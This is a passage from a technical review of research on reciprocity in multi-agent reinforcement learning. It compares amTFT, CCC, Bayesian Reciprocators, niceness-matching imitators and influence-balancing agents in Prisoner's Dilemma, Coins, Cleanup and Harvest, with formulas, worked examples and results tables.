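Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT "intention-based", which is a loose description because amTFT estimates the expected effect of what the partner did, whether or not the partner meant to do it.

They illustrate the difference between CCC and amTFT with an experiment on people. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, had one player divide $10 by rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the last. Of the other two dice, one favoured an even split and the other favoured giving the whole sum to the second player. The second player could then raise or lower the roller's earnings by up to $9, at no cost.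 CCC would respond only to how the die fell, while amTFT would respond only to which die the roller chose.

People responded more to the result of the roll than to the choice of die. A selfish result lowered the second player's response by $4.29 on average compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die rather than the fair one lowered it by $1.47. Of the 30 people who responded, 11 considered the result alone, 14 considered both the result and the choice, 5 gave the same response every time, and none considered the choice alone.

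Part of this effect came from a wish to even out the money. In a control condition, the roller had to use a die with equal chances of all three results, so the division was pure luck. A selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17, but that is only about half of $4.29. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents makes sense when people will meet again, because it may teach the other person to be more careful. They also suggest that judging by results protects against people who lie about their intentions.

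The dice result doesn't show that people generally judge by outcomes, because in repeated games most people seem to respond to their partner's intentions when they can see them. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) used the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly flipped moves from their earlier experiment, but now showed players what their partner had meant to do. More than two-thirds used strategies that responded only to intentions, and cooperation rose to the level of games without errors. When cooperation brought a small benefit, about 15% of players punished accidental defections as well, and when the benefit was large, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect and failed.

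### Later attempts to combine the signals

Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents would need to combine outcomes with forward-looking judgements of actions. Some later agents connect the two. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gives an agent an internal reward for reciprocating the effect of its partner's actions on the agent's returns.

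Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, try to recover the intention behind an action. Their agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and knows the probability ε that a move comes out as its opposite. It learns from experience how its partner tends to respond, and uses this to judge whether a defection was deliberate. If the agent expected cooperation with probability p and sees a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

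$$\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the probability that a defection was an accident is 68% for a partner the agent trusted at p = 0.95 and 50% for one it trusted at p = 0.9. The agent can therefore treat the same defection as an accident from one partner and as deliberate from another, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives both equally often.

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with a similar one that takes every move at face value. Over 5,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better until the noise reached 25%, when the two performed about equally. It also cooperated better with a copy of itself when 5% of moves flipped. But between 10% and 15%, cooperation between the copies collapsed. Both cooperated in only a quarter of rounds, and they scored less than the agents that took moves at face value.

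The collapse comes from the agents' expectations. An agent that gives its partner a 90% chance of cooperating in each round puts the chance of seven cooperative rounds in a row below 50%. If it plans that far ahead, it treats hostility as the more likely explanation and retaliates. Its partner correctly interprets the retaliation as deliberate, lowers its own estimate of cooperation and retaliates in turn.

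Forgiveness had a different drawback against win-stay lose-shift. Both kinds of agent learned to defect constantly against it, which earns as much in the long run as mutual cooperation, but the agent that inferred intentions took longer to start exploiting its partner and scored slightly less.

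## Estimating how cooperative a partner is, 2016–2025

Both amTFT and CCC classify a partner's behaviour only as cooperative or not. An agent that could estimate how cooperative its partner is could respond in proportion. Researchers have estimated this by training a network to recognise cooperative behaviour and by inferring a partner's aims from its moves.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees

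Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a network. They define a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of policies that differ in how cooperative they are. As in Leibo and colleagues' definition, long-run values take the place of the matrix-game payoffs. For two policies, with $\pi^C$ more cooperative than $\pi^D$, the payoffs from a state s are:

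$$\begin{aligned}
R(s) &= V_1(s, \pi^C, \pi^C), & S(s) &= V_1(s, \pi^C, \pi^D),\\
T(s) &= V_1(s, \pi^D, \pi^C), & P(s) &= V_1(s, \pi^D, \pi^D).
\end{aligned}$$

Player 2's payoffs must be the same with the roles swapped. The game qualifies if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S in at least one state. Unlike Leibo and colleagues' wider class, these conditions require both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). The definition includes no criterion for when one policy is more cooperative than another. In practice, that depends on how the designer produces the policies.

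Wang and colleagues used two games. Fruit Gathering is the Gathering game that Leibo and colleagues studied, in which an apple is worth 1 point and two hits from a beam remove a player for 20 frames. Apple-Pear has one apple and one pear. The blue player gets 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, the red player gets the reverse, and each step deducts 0.01 points. Cooperative players leave each other's favourite fruit alone.

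### Training two policies and mixing them

To train agents with different attitudes, Wang and colleagues add a share of the partner's reward to the agent's own:

$$r_i' = r_i + a\, r_j, \qquad 0 \leq a \leq 1.$$

An agent with a = 0 is selfish, and one with a = 1 maximises the sum of both rewards. Training uses an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Two agents can learn separately, or a single learner can control both players and maximise $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. In the second case, the probability that a player takes a given action is the sum of the probabilities of all joint moves in which that player takes it.

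Joint training worked in Apple-Pear. With equal weights, the pear counts for 0.25 if blue takes it and 0.5 if red does, so blue learns to leave it. With weights of 0.75 for blue and 0.25 for red, it counts for 0.375 if blue takes it and 0.25 if red does, so blue learns to take it. In Fruit Gathering, however, an apple is worth the same to both players, and a joint learner might let the player with the larger weight collect everything. Wang and colleagues therefore trained those agents separately, with a = 0 for the defecting policies and a = 0.5 for the cooperative ones.

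Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation would take too long, so they mix the two they have:

$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^C + (1-w)\,\pi^D.$$

At each step, the agent in effect follows the cooperative policy with probability w, called the cooperation degree, and the defecting policy otherwise. The cooperation degree gives only a ranking, so a policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. For example, if stealing the pear takes three steps in a row that only the defecting policy would take, a player with w = 0.5 completes the theft on one attempt in eight, and a player with w = 0.7 on about one in 37. Mixing can also produce a player that switches back and forth between two goals and reaches neither, as a CCC agent with a single threshold can.

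Wang and colleagues tested 11 degrees for each player in every combination. A workshop version of the paper, *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), gives the highest and lowest rewards. If these occur when both players use one of the two trained policies, as the reported pattern implies, the payoffs are roughly:

| Game | T | R | P | S |
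|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Fruit Gathering | 118 | 78.5 | 75.5 | 36 |

Both games fit the definition, but cooperation is much harder to sustain in Fruit Gathering than in Apple-Pear. In Fruit Gathering, mutual cooperation earns each player only 3 points more than mutual defection, while exploiting a cooperator earns about 40 more than cooperating with one. If the players repeated the whole game and used grim trigger, cooperation would require a discount factor of about 0.93 from one game to the next. In Apple-Pear, 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough.

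### Detecting the degree

The detector takes a sequence of recent game images and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It shares its first layers with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, which helps those layers pick out useful features. The compressed images then pass through two recurrent layers, which carry information from one image to the next. The detector doesn't need the partner's actions or rewards as input.

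Wang and colleagues trained it only on partners using one of the two trained policies, labelled 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Misjudging a defector counted twice as much as misjudging a cooperator. If the training data contain equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, a sequence that fits both policies equally well should therefore score 1/3 instead of 1/2.

They then tested the detector on partners with all 11 degrees of cooperation. On average, it ranked them correctly in both games, and its output rose almost linearly with the true degree. They plot these results but give no error rate. The output also depended on the agent's own policy, so they fitted a separate correction line for each of the agent's degrees.

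Strictly speaking, the output is the probability that the partner is a full cooperator. Given a long enough sequence from a half-hearted partner, a perfect classifier would usually come down firmly on one side, because it knows of only two kinds of partner. The graded estimate comes from short sequences and from averaging. In Fruit Gathering the agent uses 50 images at a time and updates its running estimate c with each new reading $\hat{c}$:

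$$c_t = (1-\alpha)\,c_{t-1} + \alpha\,\hat{c}_t, \qquad \alpha = 0.02.$$

If the readings change suddenly, the estimate takes about 34 steps to move halfway to the new level. In Apple-Pear, α is 1, so the agent uses only the latest reading.

The agent then plays a policy slightly more cooperative than it estimates its partner to be. This addition, which Wang and colleagues call the reciprocation level, lets two agents that start by defecting gradually reach cooperation. With an addition of 0.05 and perfect detection, they would need about 20 updates at α = 1 and nearly 1,000 at α = 0.02. The addition must be larger than any systematic error in the detector. If each agent rates the other 0.1 too low and adds only 0.05, both move towards defection.

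If the addition is too large, a partner can exploit the agent, as with generous tit-for-tat. The partner does best by cooperating as little as it can while the agent still cooperates fully. If payoffs in Fruit Gathering changed in proportion to the degree of cooperation, an addition of 0.05 would let such a partner earn about 80.5 points and leave the agent with 76.4. With an addition of 0.07, the agent would earn no more than under mutual defection.

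### Results against copies and switching partners

Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starts. In Apple-Pear this took only a few games, partly because a player close to its favourite fruit takes it whether it is cooperating or defecting, and so looks cooperative. Fruit Gathering took longer because both players had to stop firing.

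Wang and colleagues also tried partners that alternated between full cooperation and full defection, switching every 50 to 200 games in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. The agent's detection was less accurate when the partner switched quickly.

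This shows that the agent can follow a change in its partner, but not that reciprocity benefits it. The partner changed its behavior on a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent did, so the agent should have earned the most by always defecting. A test of reciprocity needs a partner that can respond to it, or at least a comparison like IncentC.

The detector was tested only on partners that were mixtures of the same two policies. The workshop version claims that it would also rate unfamiliar partners correctly, because defectors in Fruit Gathering fire the beam and differ only in how often. But a partner who took most of the apples by getting to them first would rarely need to fire and might be rated a cooperator, while one who fired at empty squares might be rated a defector.

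### Inferring a partner's intention

*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that needs no examples of earlier partners. The model predicts how a player would move if it intended to cooperate and if it intended to compete, then compares these predictions with what the player did.

A cooperating player imagines a single planner who controls both players and maximises $wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$, and then carries out its own part of the plan. A competing player maximises its own reward on the assumption that its partner will head for a goal and ignore it. In both cases the player usually chooses the best action but sometimes chooses a worse one, so each intention I gives every move a probability. Bayes' rule then gives

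$$P(I \mid \text{moves}) \propto P(\text{moves} \mid I)\,P(I).$$

If both players reach their goals in a social dilemma, that is therefore strong evidence of cooperation, but in a game where their interests hardly conflict, they may both have been competing. Once the model has estimated the partner's intention, it can apply a simple rule such as tit-for-tat to intentions instead of moves.

The model also learns the weight w. In one game, one player has to walk around the other. The player who makes the detour earns 7 points and the other earns 9. An impartial planner rates both outcomes equally. If player A made the detour last time, the model shifts w in player B's favour and predicts that A will make it again. This settles who should give way, but it also rewards the player who holds out.

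To test the model, about 50 pairs of people played 30 rounds of each of four grid games under Munoz de Cote and Littman's rules. The model used each pair's earlier rounds to predict whether both players would reach a goal in the next one. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and observed frequencies for the full model and for versions with only one of the two intentions.

| Game | Full model | Competition only | Cooperation only |
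|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game A | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma C | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma D | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

Both intentions are clearly needed to explain how people behave in the social dilemmas. The correlations of 0.97 are less impressive than they look, because the model is given each pair's earlier play. Predicting that a pair will repeat its last result might also do well, but the paper doesn't compare the model with this prediction. It also doesn't test how well an agent using the model would play.

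### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, do build such a player, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about another player's payoff only as far as it believes that the other player does the same. Player i maximises

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\, R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff and $B_{ij}$ is the probability it assigns to player j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. The alternatives include a selfish type, which cares only about its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values everyone's payoff equally.

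In their simplest game, a player can keep its money or pay 1 to give the other player 3. A reciprocator gives if $3B_{ij}$ is greater than 1, that is, if it considers the other player more than 1/3 likely to be a reciprocator.

Suppose Bob, a reciprocator, meets Alice. He starts with the paper's prior of 50% that she is one too, and divides the rest equally between selfish and altruistic. Also suppose that 10% of moves come out as the opposite of what the player intended. If Alice moves first and keeps her money, the probability of that move is 0.1 for a reciprocator, 0.9 for a selfish player and 0.1 for an altruist. The new probability that she is a reciprocator is

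$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 17\%.$$

Bob therefore keeps his money. The table shows what he would conclude in this and other situations.

| What happened | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic | Bob's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% | Give |
| Alice kept | 17% | 75% | 8% | Keep |
| Alice gave | 64% | 4% | 32% | Give |
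| Bob kept by accident, then Alice kept | 64% | 32% | 4% | Give |
| Bob kept by accident, then Alice gave | 17% | 8% | 75% | Keep |

Bob's opinion of Alice falls if she refuses first, but rises if she refuses after he has just refused her, because a reciprocator would have good reason to do that. Bob gives on his next turn, which brings Alice's estimate of the probability that he is a reciprocator back to 50%, and she gives again. The accident leads to one round of retaliation, as it does between two contrite tit-for-tat players.

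To judge whether Alice's refusal was justified, Bob needs to know what she believed about him, which depends on what she thought he believed, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that both players saw the same events and know that they did, so they can use one set of beliefs for both players.

They tested the reciprocator in a simulator called the Game Generator, in which every decision has new options, costs and benefits. Ten players of the three types met in pairs, and players tended to copy the types that earned more. Selfish players came to dominate when each pair made only one or two decisions, but reciprocators dominated when each pair made three or more. With nine decisions per pair, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of moves went wrong.

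In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added the reciprocator to a population with tit-for-tat, its generous version, win-stay lose-shift and several other fixed rules. Cooperation survived at error rates two to three times higher than the 10% above which it collapsed without the reciprocator. Constant defection still won when games were very short or cooperation brought little benefit. These results measure how common a type becomes in a population, and a type can spread by cooperating with its own kind and exploiting others.

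Mistakes in perception harmed cooperation more than mistakes in action. In a version where players met only once but watched one another's behaviour, cooperation survived when more than 20% of moves were not the ones players intended. Selfish players took over when players misperceived 7.5% of what they watched, because the players then held different beliefs while assuming that they agreed. Contrite tit-for-tat fails for the same reason.

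### What each method needs, and whom it misreads

Wang and colleagues' agent needs a simulator and long training, but during play it needs only the game images. The intention model needs the rules and both players' rewards, and the game must be small enough to solve. The Bayesian Reciprocator needs the payoffs of every option and a list of the partner types it might meet. In the experiments, its prior covered every type in the population, and it faced only one-step decisions. In Coins, it would first need to work out how each type would move around the board.

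A partner who fits none of the listed types can exploit an agent that infers its partner's type this way. Suppose Alice alternates between giving and keeping, starting with a gift. Bob's estimate of the probability that she is a reciprocator rises to 64% after each gift and returns to 50% after each refusal, so he always gives. Alice averages 2.5 points a round and Bob 0.5, when both would have earned 2 by always giving. If only 10% of moves are errors, a reciprocator is very unlikely to refuse half the time, but a selfish player is no more likely to produce that pattern. Bayes' rule only compares the listed types, so the pattern doesn't count against Alice being a reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that conditional cooperation of this kind "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", which doesn't hold for a partner like Alice.

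The reciprocator can also mistake a generous tit-for-tat player for an altruist. In the last row of the table, Bob stops giving after Alice forgives his accident. He would also stop giving to a generous tit-for-tat player who happened to forgive him, until that player retaliated.

People seem to use a finer scale. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked participants to predict how others would divide payoffs. A model with a continuous range of motives outperformed more than 15,000 models with separate types at matching these predictions. A reciprocator with such a range could recognise that the alternating Alice is partly cooperative.

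A better estimate of how cooperative a partner is doesn't by itself make an agent cooperate. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that infer a partner's tendency to cooperate on a continuous scale. Recognising a cooperative partner made them only slightly more cooperative, and those that gave little weight to the partner's payoff still mostly defected. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this problem because it uses its estimate to set how much weight it gives the partner's payoff.

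An agent's own payoffs can also bias its estimate of a partner, making it more likely to misjudge partners unlike itself. *Mind or Message?* (2026) had agents infer a partner's priorities from a transcript and varied only the agents' own payoffs. The agents identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when their payoffs matched the partner's and 51.6% of the time when the two were opposed.

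Doubt about the model can undermine cooperation too. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses players who cooperate because they believe their partner is altruistic. They keep cooperating only if their confidence in that belief is above a threshold, and cooperation can break down even when the belief supports it. An agent that allowed for partner types missing from its list would be harder to fool, but it might stop cooperating with honest partners.

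## Agents rewarded for matching their partners' behaviour, 2019–2024

The agents described so far choose between two ready-made policies, or mix them, using a programmer-written rule. Eccles and colleagues objected that this approach needs the partner's rewards for training, works only for two players and depends on planning ahead. They also doubted that every game has a well-defined pair of extremes, since players can cooperate to many degrees. They instead trained an agent to reciprocate by rewarding it for being as nice to its partner as its partner was to it.

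### Innovators and imitators

Two kinds of agent learn side by side in their experiments. An innovator is an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator uses the same policy-gradient method, but receives an extra reward on top of its points from the game:

$$r_{\text{int}} = -(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2.$$

N is an agent's niceness, a running measure of how much its recent behaviour has helped or harmed the other agent. The extra reward is a penalty that disappears when both agents have been equally nice, so an imitator can lose reward by being too nice or too harsh. If the imitator learns to match the innovator within each game, any harm the innovator does soon comes back to it, and the innovator's selfish learning leads it to behave better.

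Eccles and colleagues divide the penalty by its average in each batch of training data and multiply it by a weight tuned for each game. The pressure to match therefore doesn't fade as the imitator improves. (The divisor has to be the average size of the penalty. Dividing by the average itself, which is negative, as the printed formula does, would turn the penalty into a bonus.)

Niceness adds up a score n for each action, with older actions counting for less:

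$$N_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-i}\, n(s_i, a_i).$$

In the simpler version, the designer writes the scores by hand. In Coins, taking the partner's coin scores −1 and everything else scores 0.

The discount γ, which is separate from the discount on future rewards, determines how long past actions influence the imitator. If the innovator takes the imitator's coin at step 0 and does no harm afterwards, the innovator's niceness starts at −1 and fades towards 0, while the imitator's stays at 0 throughout.

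| γ | Innovator's niceness after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Last step at which retaliation reduces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.33 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 3 |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.36 | 13 |
| 0.99 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.82 | 68 |

The last column follows from the formula for the penalty. Just before retaliating at step m, the imitator is nicer than the innovator by $\gamma^m$. Taking a coin of the innovator's colour lowers the imitator's niceness by 1, which leaves it less nice than the innovator by $1 - \gamma^m$. Retaliating therefore shrinks the gap only if $\gamma^m$ is greater than 1/2.

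At γ = 0.8, the imitator forgives so quickly that it will seldom get a chance to retaliate. At γ = 0.99, it may retaliate more than 60 steps after a theft, even if the innovator has behaved well since. Eccles and colleagues used 0.95, but in their version of Coins a new coin of the innovator's colour appears only about every 20 steps, so many thefts must still pass without retaliation.

One retaliation nearly evens the scores, because the imitator also counts its own thefts. If it retaliates at step 5, the innovator's score is −0.77 and the imitator's is −1. A second imitator in the innovator's place would gain nothing from the matching reward by retaliating in turn, since that would widen the gap from 0.23 to 0.77. By contrast, two amTFT agents with no tolerance can keep retaliating against each other forever after one mistake.

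### A network that estimates niceness

Hand-written scores require the designer to know what counts as nice in each game. In the second version, the imitator learns this with a niceness network, which estimates how the innovator's behaviour affects the imitator's own future rewards. The score for an action is

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where Q is the imitator's expected return given the innovator's state and action, and V is its expected return given the state alone. Because niceness measures what the agent itself lost or gained, it doesn't mistake an unusually efficient partner for a cheat, as the debit in amTFT can.

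The imitator also has to score its own behaviour but doesn't see the innovator's rewards, so it runs its own actions through the same network, as if the two had changed places. This works only in symmetric games, where both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view. The estimates are also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, so an extra training term discourages the imitator from straying far from the innovator's policy.

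A less obvious weakness is that V depends on what the innovator usually does. Suppose an innovator standing next to the imitator's coin takes it with probability p. Ignoring later rewards, V is −2p, and taking the coin scores −2 + 2p. The theft scores −1.8 if the innovator steals one time in ten. If it steals nine times in ten, the score is only −0.2, which is almost neutral, because V already includes most of the expected loss.

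Eccles and colleagues checked the network on 100 games of Coins between trained agents. Taking the imitator's coin scored −0.35 on average, while all other moves, including taking the innovator's own coin, scored close to zero. The network had learned which action was harmful, but the penalty it gave was far smaller than the 2 points an agent loses when its coin is taken. The innovator's habits may explain part of the difference, and the network also gives negative scores to steps towards the imitator's coin.

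### Results in Coins

Pairs with either kind of imitator earned more than two selfish learners and left more coins to their owners. But Eccles and colleagues report that neither version matched the near-perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich had achieved with amTFT. They give no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They attribute the difference to amTFT's sharp switches, which make its response clearer and give a selfish learner a stronger signal. The short memory calculated above may also have contributed, since an innovator learns little from thefts that draw no response.

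### Cleanup and Harvest

The other two games have five players, who collect apples worth 1 point each and see only part of the map. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact rules.

In Cleanup, waste appears in a river with probability 0.5 at each step, until it covers 40% of the river. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in a separate field, and at 40% none grow. The river starts at 40%, so nobody can earn anything until someone cleans it. Cleaning earns no points and takes a player away from the apples.

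In Harvest, an empty spot regrows its apple at each step with probability 0.5% if one apple remains within two squares, 2% if two remain and 5% if three or more do. If none remain, the apple never grows back. Each player gains by picking quickly, but together they can strip the map long before the game ends at step 1,000. In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to fine another player 50.

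To confirm that Cleanup and Harvest were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues measured what a cooperator and a defector earned as the number of other cooperators varied. They produced defectors in Cleanup by removing some players' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by stopping some players from picking apples in sparse areas. They also got agents to cooperate in Cleanup by penalising them for earning more than the others, but found these agents easy to exploit.

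Eccles and colleagues trained one innovator with four imitators. They wrote the rules for scoring niceness by hand. In Cleanup, an agent scored 1 point for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, each apple it picked scored as many points as there were apples nearby, up to three.

In Cleanup, groups with imitators cleaned and earned much more than groups of five selfish agents. Imitators that used the niceness network did almost as well as those that used hand-written scores. In one typical game, the innovator cleaned from time to time and several imitators joined it. The innovator had a strong incentive to clean because doing so brought up to four helpers, even though any agent could take the apples that grew. Each innovator would have less influence in a group with several innovators.

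In Harvest, the selfish agents picked their apples too early, on average 10% of the way through the game, compared with 50% for perfectly even picking. Groups with imitators also over-picked at first, but later in training they learned to spread out their picking and earned more. These groups recovered faster and more fully with the hand-written scores than with the network.

### Is it reciprocity?

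To see whether imitators responded to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every agent's next action in Cleanup. They measured influence by the strength of the connection the network learned from one agent to another. This was 0.27 between selfish agents.

| Imitators' measure of niceness | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on innovator | Imitators' influence on each other |
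|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scores | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The innovator's influence is very clear with hand-written scores. The evidence for learned reciprocity is much weaker, because the innovator's influence with the niceness network, though the largest in the group, is only slightly above the figure for selfish agents.

The researchers found further evidence in an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time. Imitators that only copied the innovator's policy did no better than selfish agents. This copying happens over many games and doesn't depend on what the innovator has just done, so the innovator has nothing to respond to. With the niceness reward alone, only some training runs led to cooperation.

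Eccles and colleagues then placed several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean in a group without imitators and continued training them. Cleaning and rewards fell quickly. The innovator had cleaned because doing so increased its reward, and it stopped when no other agent matched it. This supports the claim that reciprocity sustained the cooperation. However, the experiments include no partner that keeps defecting whatever the imitators do, so they provide no equivalent of the Safety score used for amTFT.

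### Reciprocators: repaying a partner's influence

Zhou and colleagues call their agents Reciprocators. A Reciprocator also compares what its partner did with what the partner usually does, but instead of matching niceness, it keeps a balance of influence in both directions. The influence of player i's action on player j is

$$VI_{i \to j} = Q_j(s, a_i, a_j) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i' \sim \pi_i}\left[Q_j(s, a_i', a_j)\right],$$

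which is j's expected return after the action minus its average over the actions i might have taken. The balance B adds the partner's influence on the agent and subtracts the agent's influence on the partner:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + VI_{\text{partner} \to \text{agent}} - VI_{\text{agent} \to \text{partner}}.$$

At each step the agent's extra reward is

$$r_t = B_{t-1} \times VI_{\text{agent} \to \text{partner}}.$$

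If the balance is negative, the agent gains by harming its partner, and if it is positive, by helping.

In one example, both players in a game of Coins steal half the coins they could, and only immediate rewards count. The victim of a theft loses 2 points, compared with an average loss of 1, so the theft has an influence of −1. Leaving the coin has an influence of +1. If the partner steals, the balance falls from 0 to −1. Stealing back then gives the agent a reward of (−1) × (−1) = 1 and returns the balance to 0. Leaving the partner's coin would instead give the agent a reward of −1 and lower the balance to −2.

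The rule also encourages the agent to make amends. If it steals without provocation, the balance rises to +1. Another theft would then reduce its reward by 1, while leaving the next coin alone would add 1 and return the balance to zero. But when the balance is zero, so is the extra reward, so the rule gives the agent no incentive to cooperate first.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against agents that were learning at the same time. On their scale, mutual cooperation earns about −1 and mutual defection about −2. One opponent, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), learns over many complete training runs how to steer a partner's learning.

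| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | Selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | Selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| Selfish learner | MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |

When agents learned from an exact formula for the value of the game, a single Reciprocator brought a selfish learner close to full cooperation without exploiting it, and MFOS gained only a small advantage over a Reciprocator. The Reciprocator still taught a selfish learner to cooperate when the agents had to learn by playing rounds, but its own cooperation fluctuated.

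As in the niceness network, the cause is dependence on habit. Once the selfish learner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer counts as influence, and the extra reward shrinks. The Reciprocator then follows the game's own rewards and starts to exploit its partner. Its debt to the partner grows and the partner also begins to defect, which together push the Reciprocator back towards cooperation. Training the baseline on several past episodes slows this drift and makes it harder for a partner to have its defection treated as normal.

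In Coins, two Reciprocators soon learned to collect their own colours and earned about 8 points each per 32-step game. A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator also shifted towards collecting its own coins. The second result is stronger evidence, because giving both players the Reciprocator's extra reward arguably makes the game itself more cooperative. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that Coins may not require memory, since the positions on the board often reveal what the players have just done. They did not have the computing power to test their agents in games designed to require a longer memory.

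### Successors

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the idea of matching to a group norm. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, by Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), agents playing Cleanup lose reward if their own cleaning, c, differs from the group's average, $\bar c$:

$$r_{\text{int}} = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c,\, 0) - \beta \max(c - \bar{c},\, 0).$$

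The formula had already appeared in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). In the 2025 experiments, α is between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so cleaning too little is penalised about 15 times as heavily as cleaning too much by the same amount. The imitators' penalty is the same in both cases. The unequal penalty should make it easier for a group to increase its cleaning, because a player who cleans more than the average loses little, while the others are penalised heavily for falling below the rising average.

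Hughes and colleagues compared these agents with 120 people. Both groups cleaned and earned more when players could tell each other apart and see how much each had cleaned, and both shared the work by taking turns. The agreement is encouraging, but the designers had specified that cleaning was what counted, as with hand-written niceness. Hughes and colleagues also argue that anonymity should not affect Eccles and colleagues' imitators, because these respond only to the level of niceness. That seems doubtful, since each imitator's reward depends on the conduct of one particular player.

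Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, return to switching between two policies, but their agent learns both from its own rewards. It predicts the partner's reply to each of its possible actions, then uses its own Q function with the roles reversed to estimate what the pair of actions is worth to the partner. Adding this estimate to its own value gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a defecting one. While cooperating, the agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expected:

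$$G_t = \max(0,\ G_{t-1} + \delta_t).$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the value the agent would expect from a cooperative partner minus the value of what the partner did. If G passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps. Because G never falls below zero, a partner can't use earlier cooperation to offset later defection, as it can with a CCC agent.

In the tests, the agent's partner was a selfish learner trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Two PPO learners earned a total of 2 points out of a possible 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the switching agent replaced one of them, the total rose to 5.99, even when that agent was learning its policies at the same time. Without switching, the cooperative policy earned 0.7 points and its PPO partner earned 3.7.

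Switching did not clearly help in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Joint reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 18 with the purely cooperative agent and 16 with the switching agent, and the runs varied too much to separate these figures reliably. The switching agent attempted far more attacks with its beam. A hit puts the other player out of action for five rounds, but that player can't clean the river during that time, so the punishment also harms the switching agent.

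In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) use no extra reward. Their agents learn models of how others respond to reputations and use these models to calculate how an action will affect their own later rewards.

### Switching rules and learned responses

The methods differ in what they need to know and when:

| Agent | Needed for training | Needed during play |
|---|---|---|
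| amTFT | Both players' rewards | A view of the partner's actions, and a simulator or accurate values |
| CCC | Both players' rewards | Its own rewards |
| Imitator with niceness network | Its own rewards and the innovator's states and actions | Its own observations |
| Reciprocator | The full state and everyone's actions and rewards | The state and the history of play |
| Morri and colleagues' agent | Its own rewards, the full state and both players' actions | The state and both players' actions |

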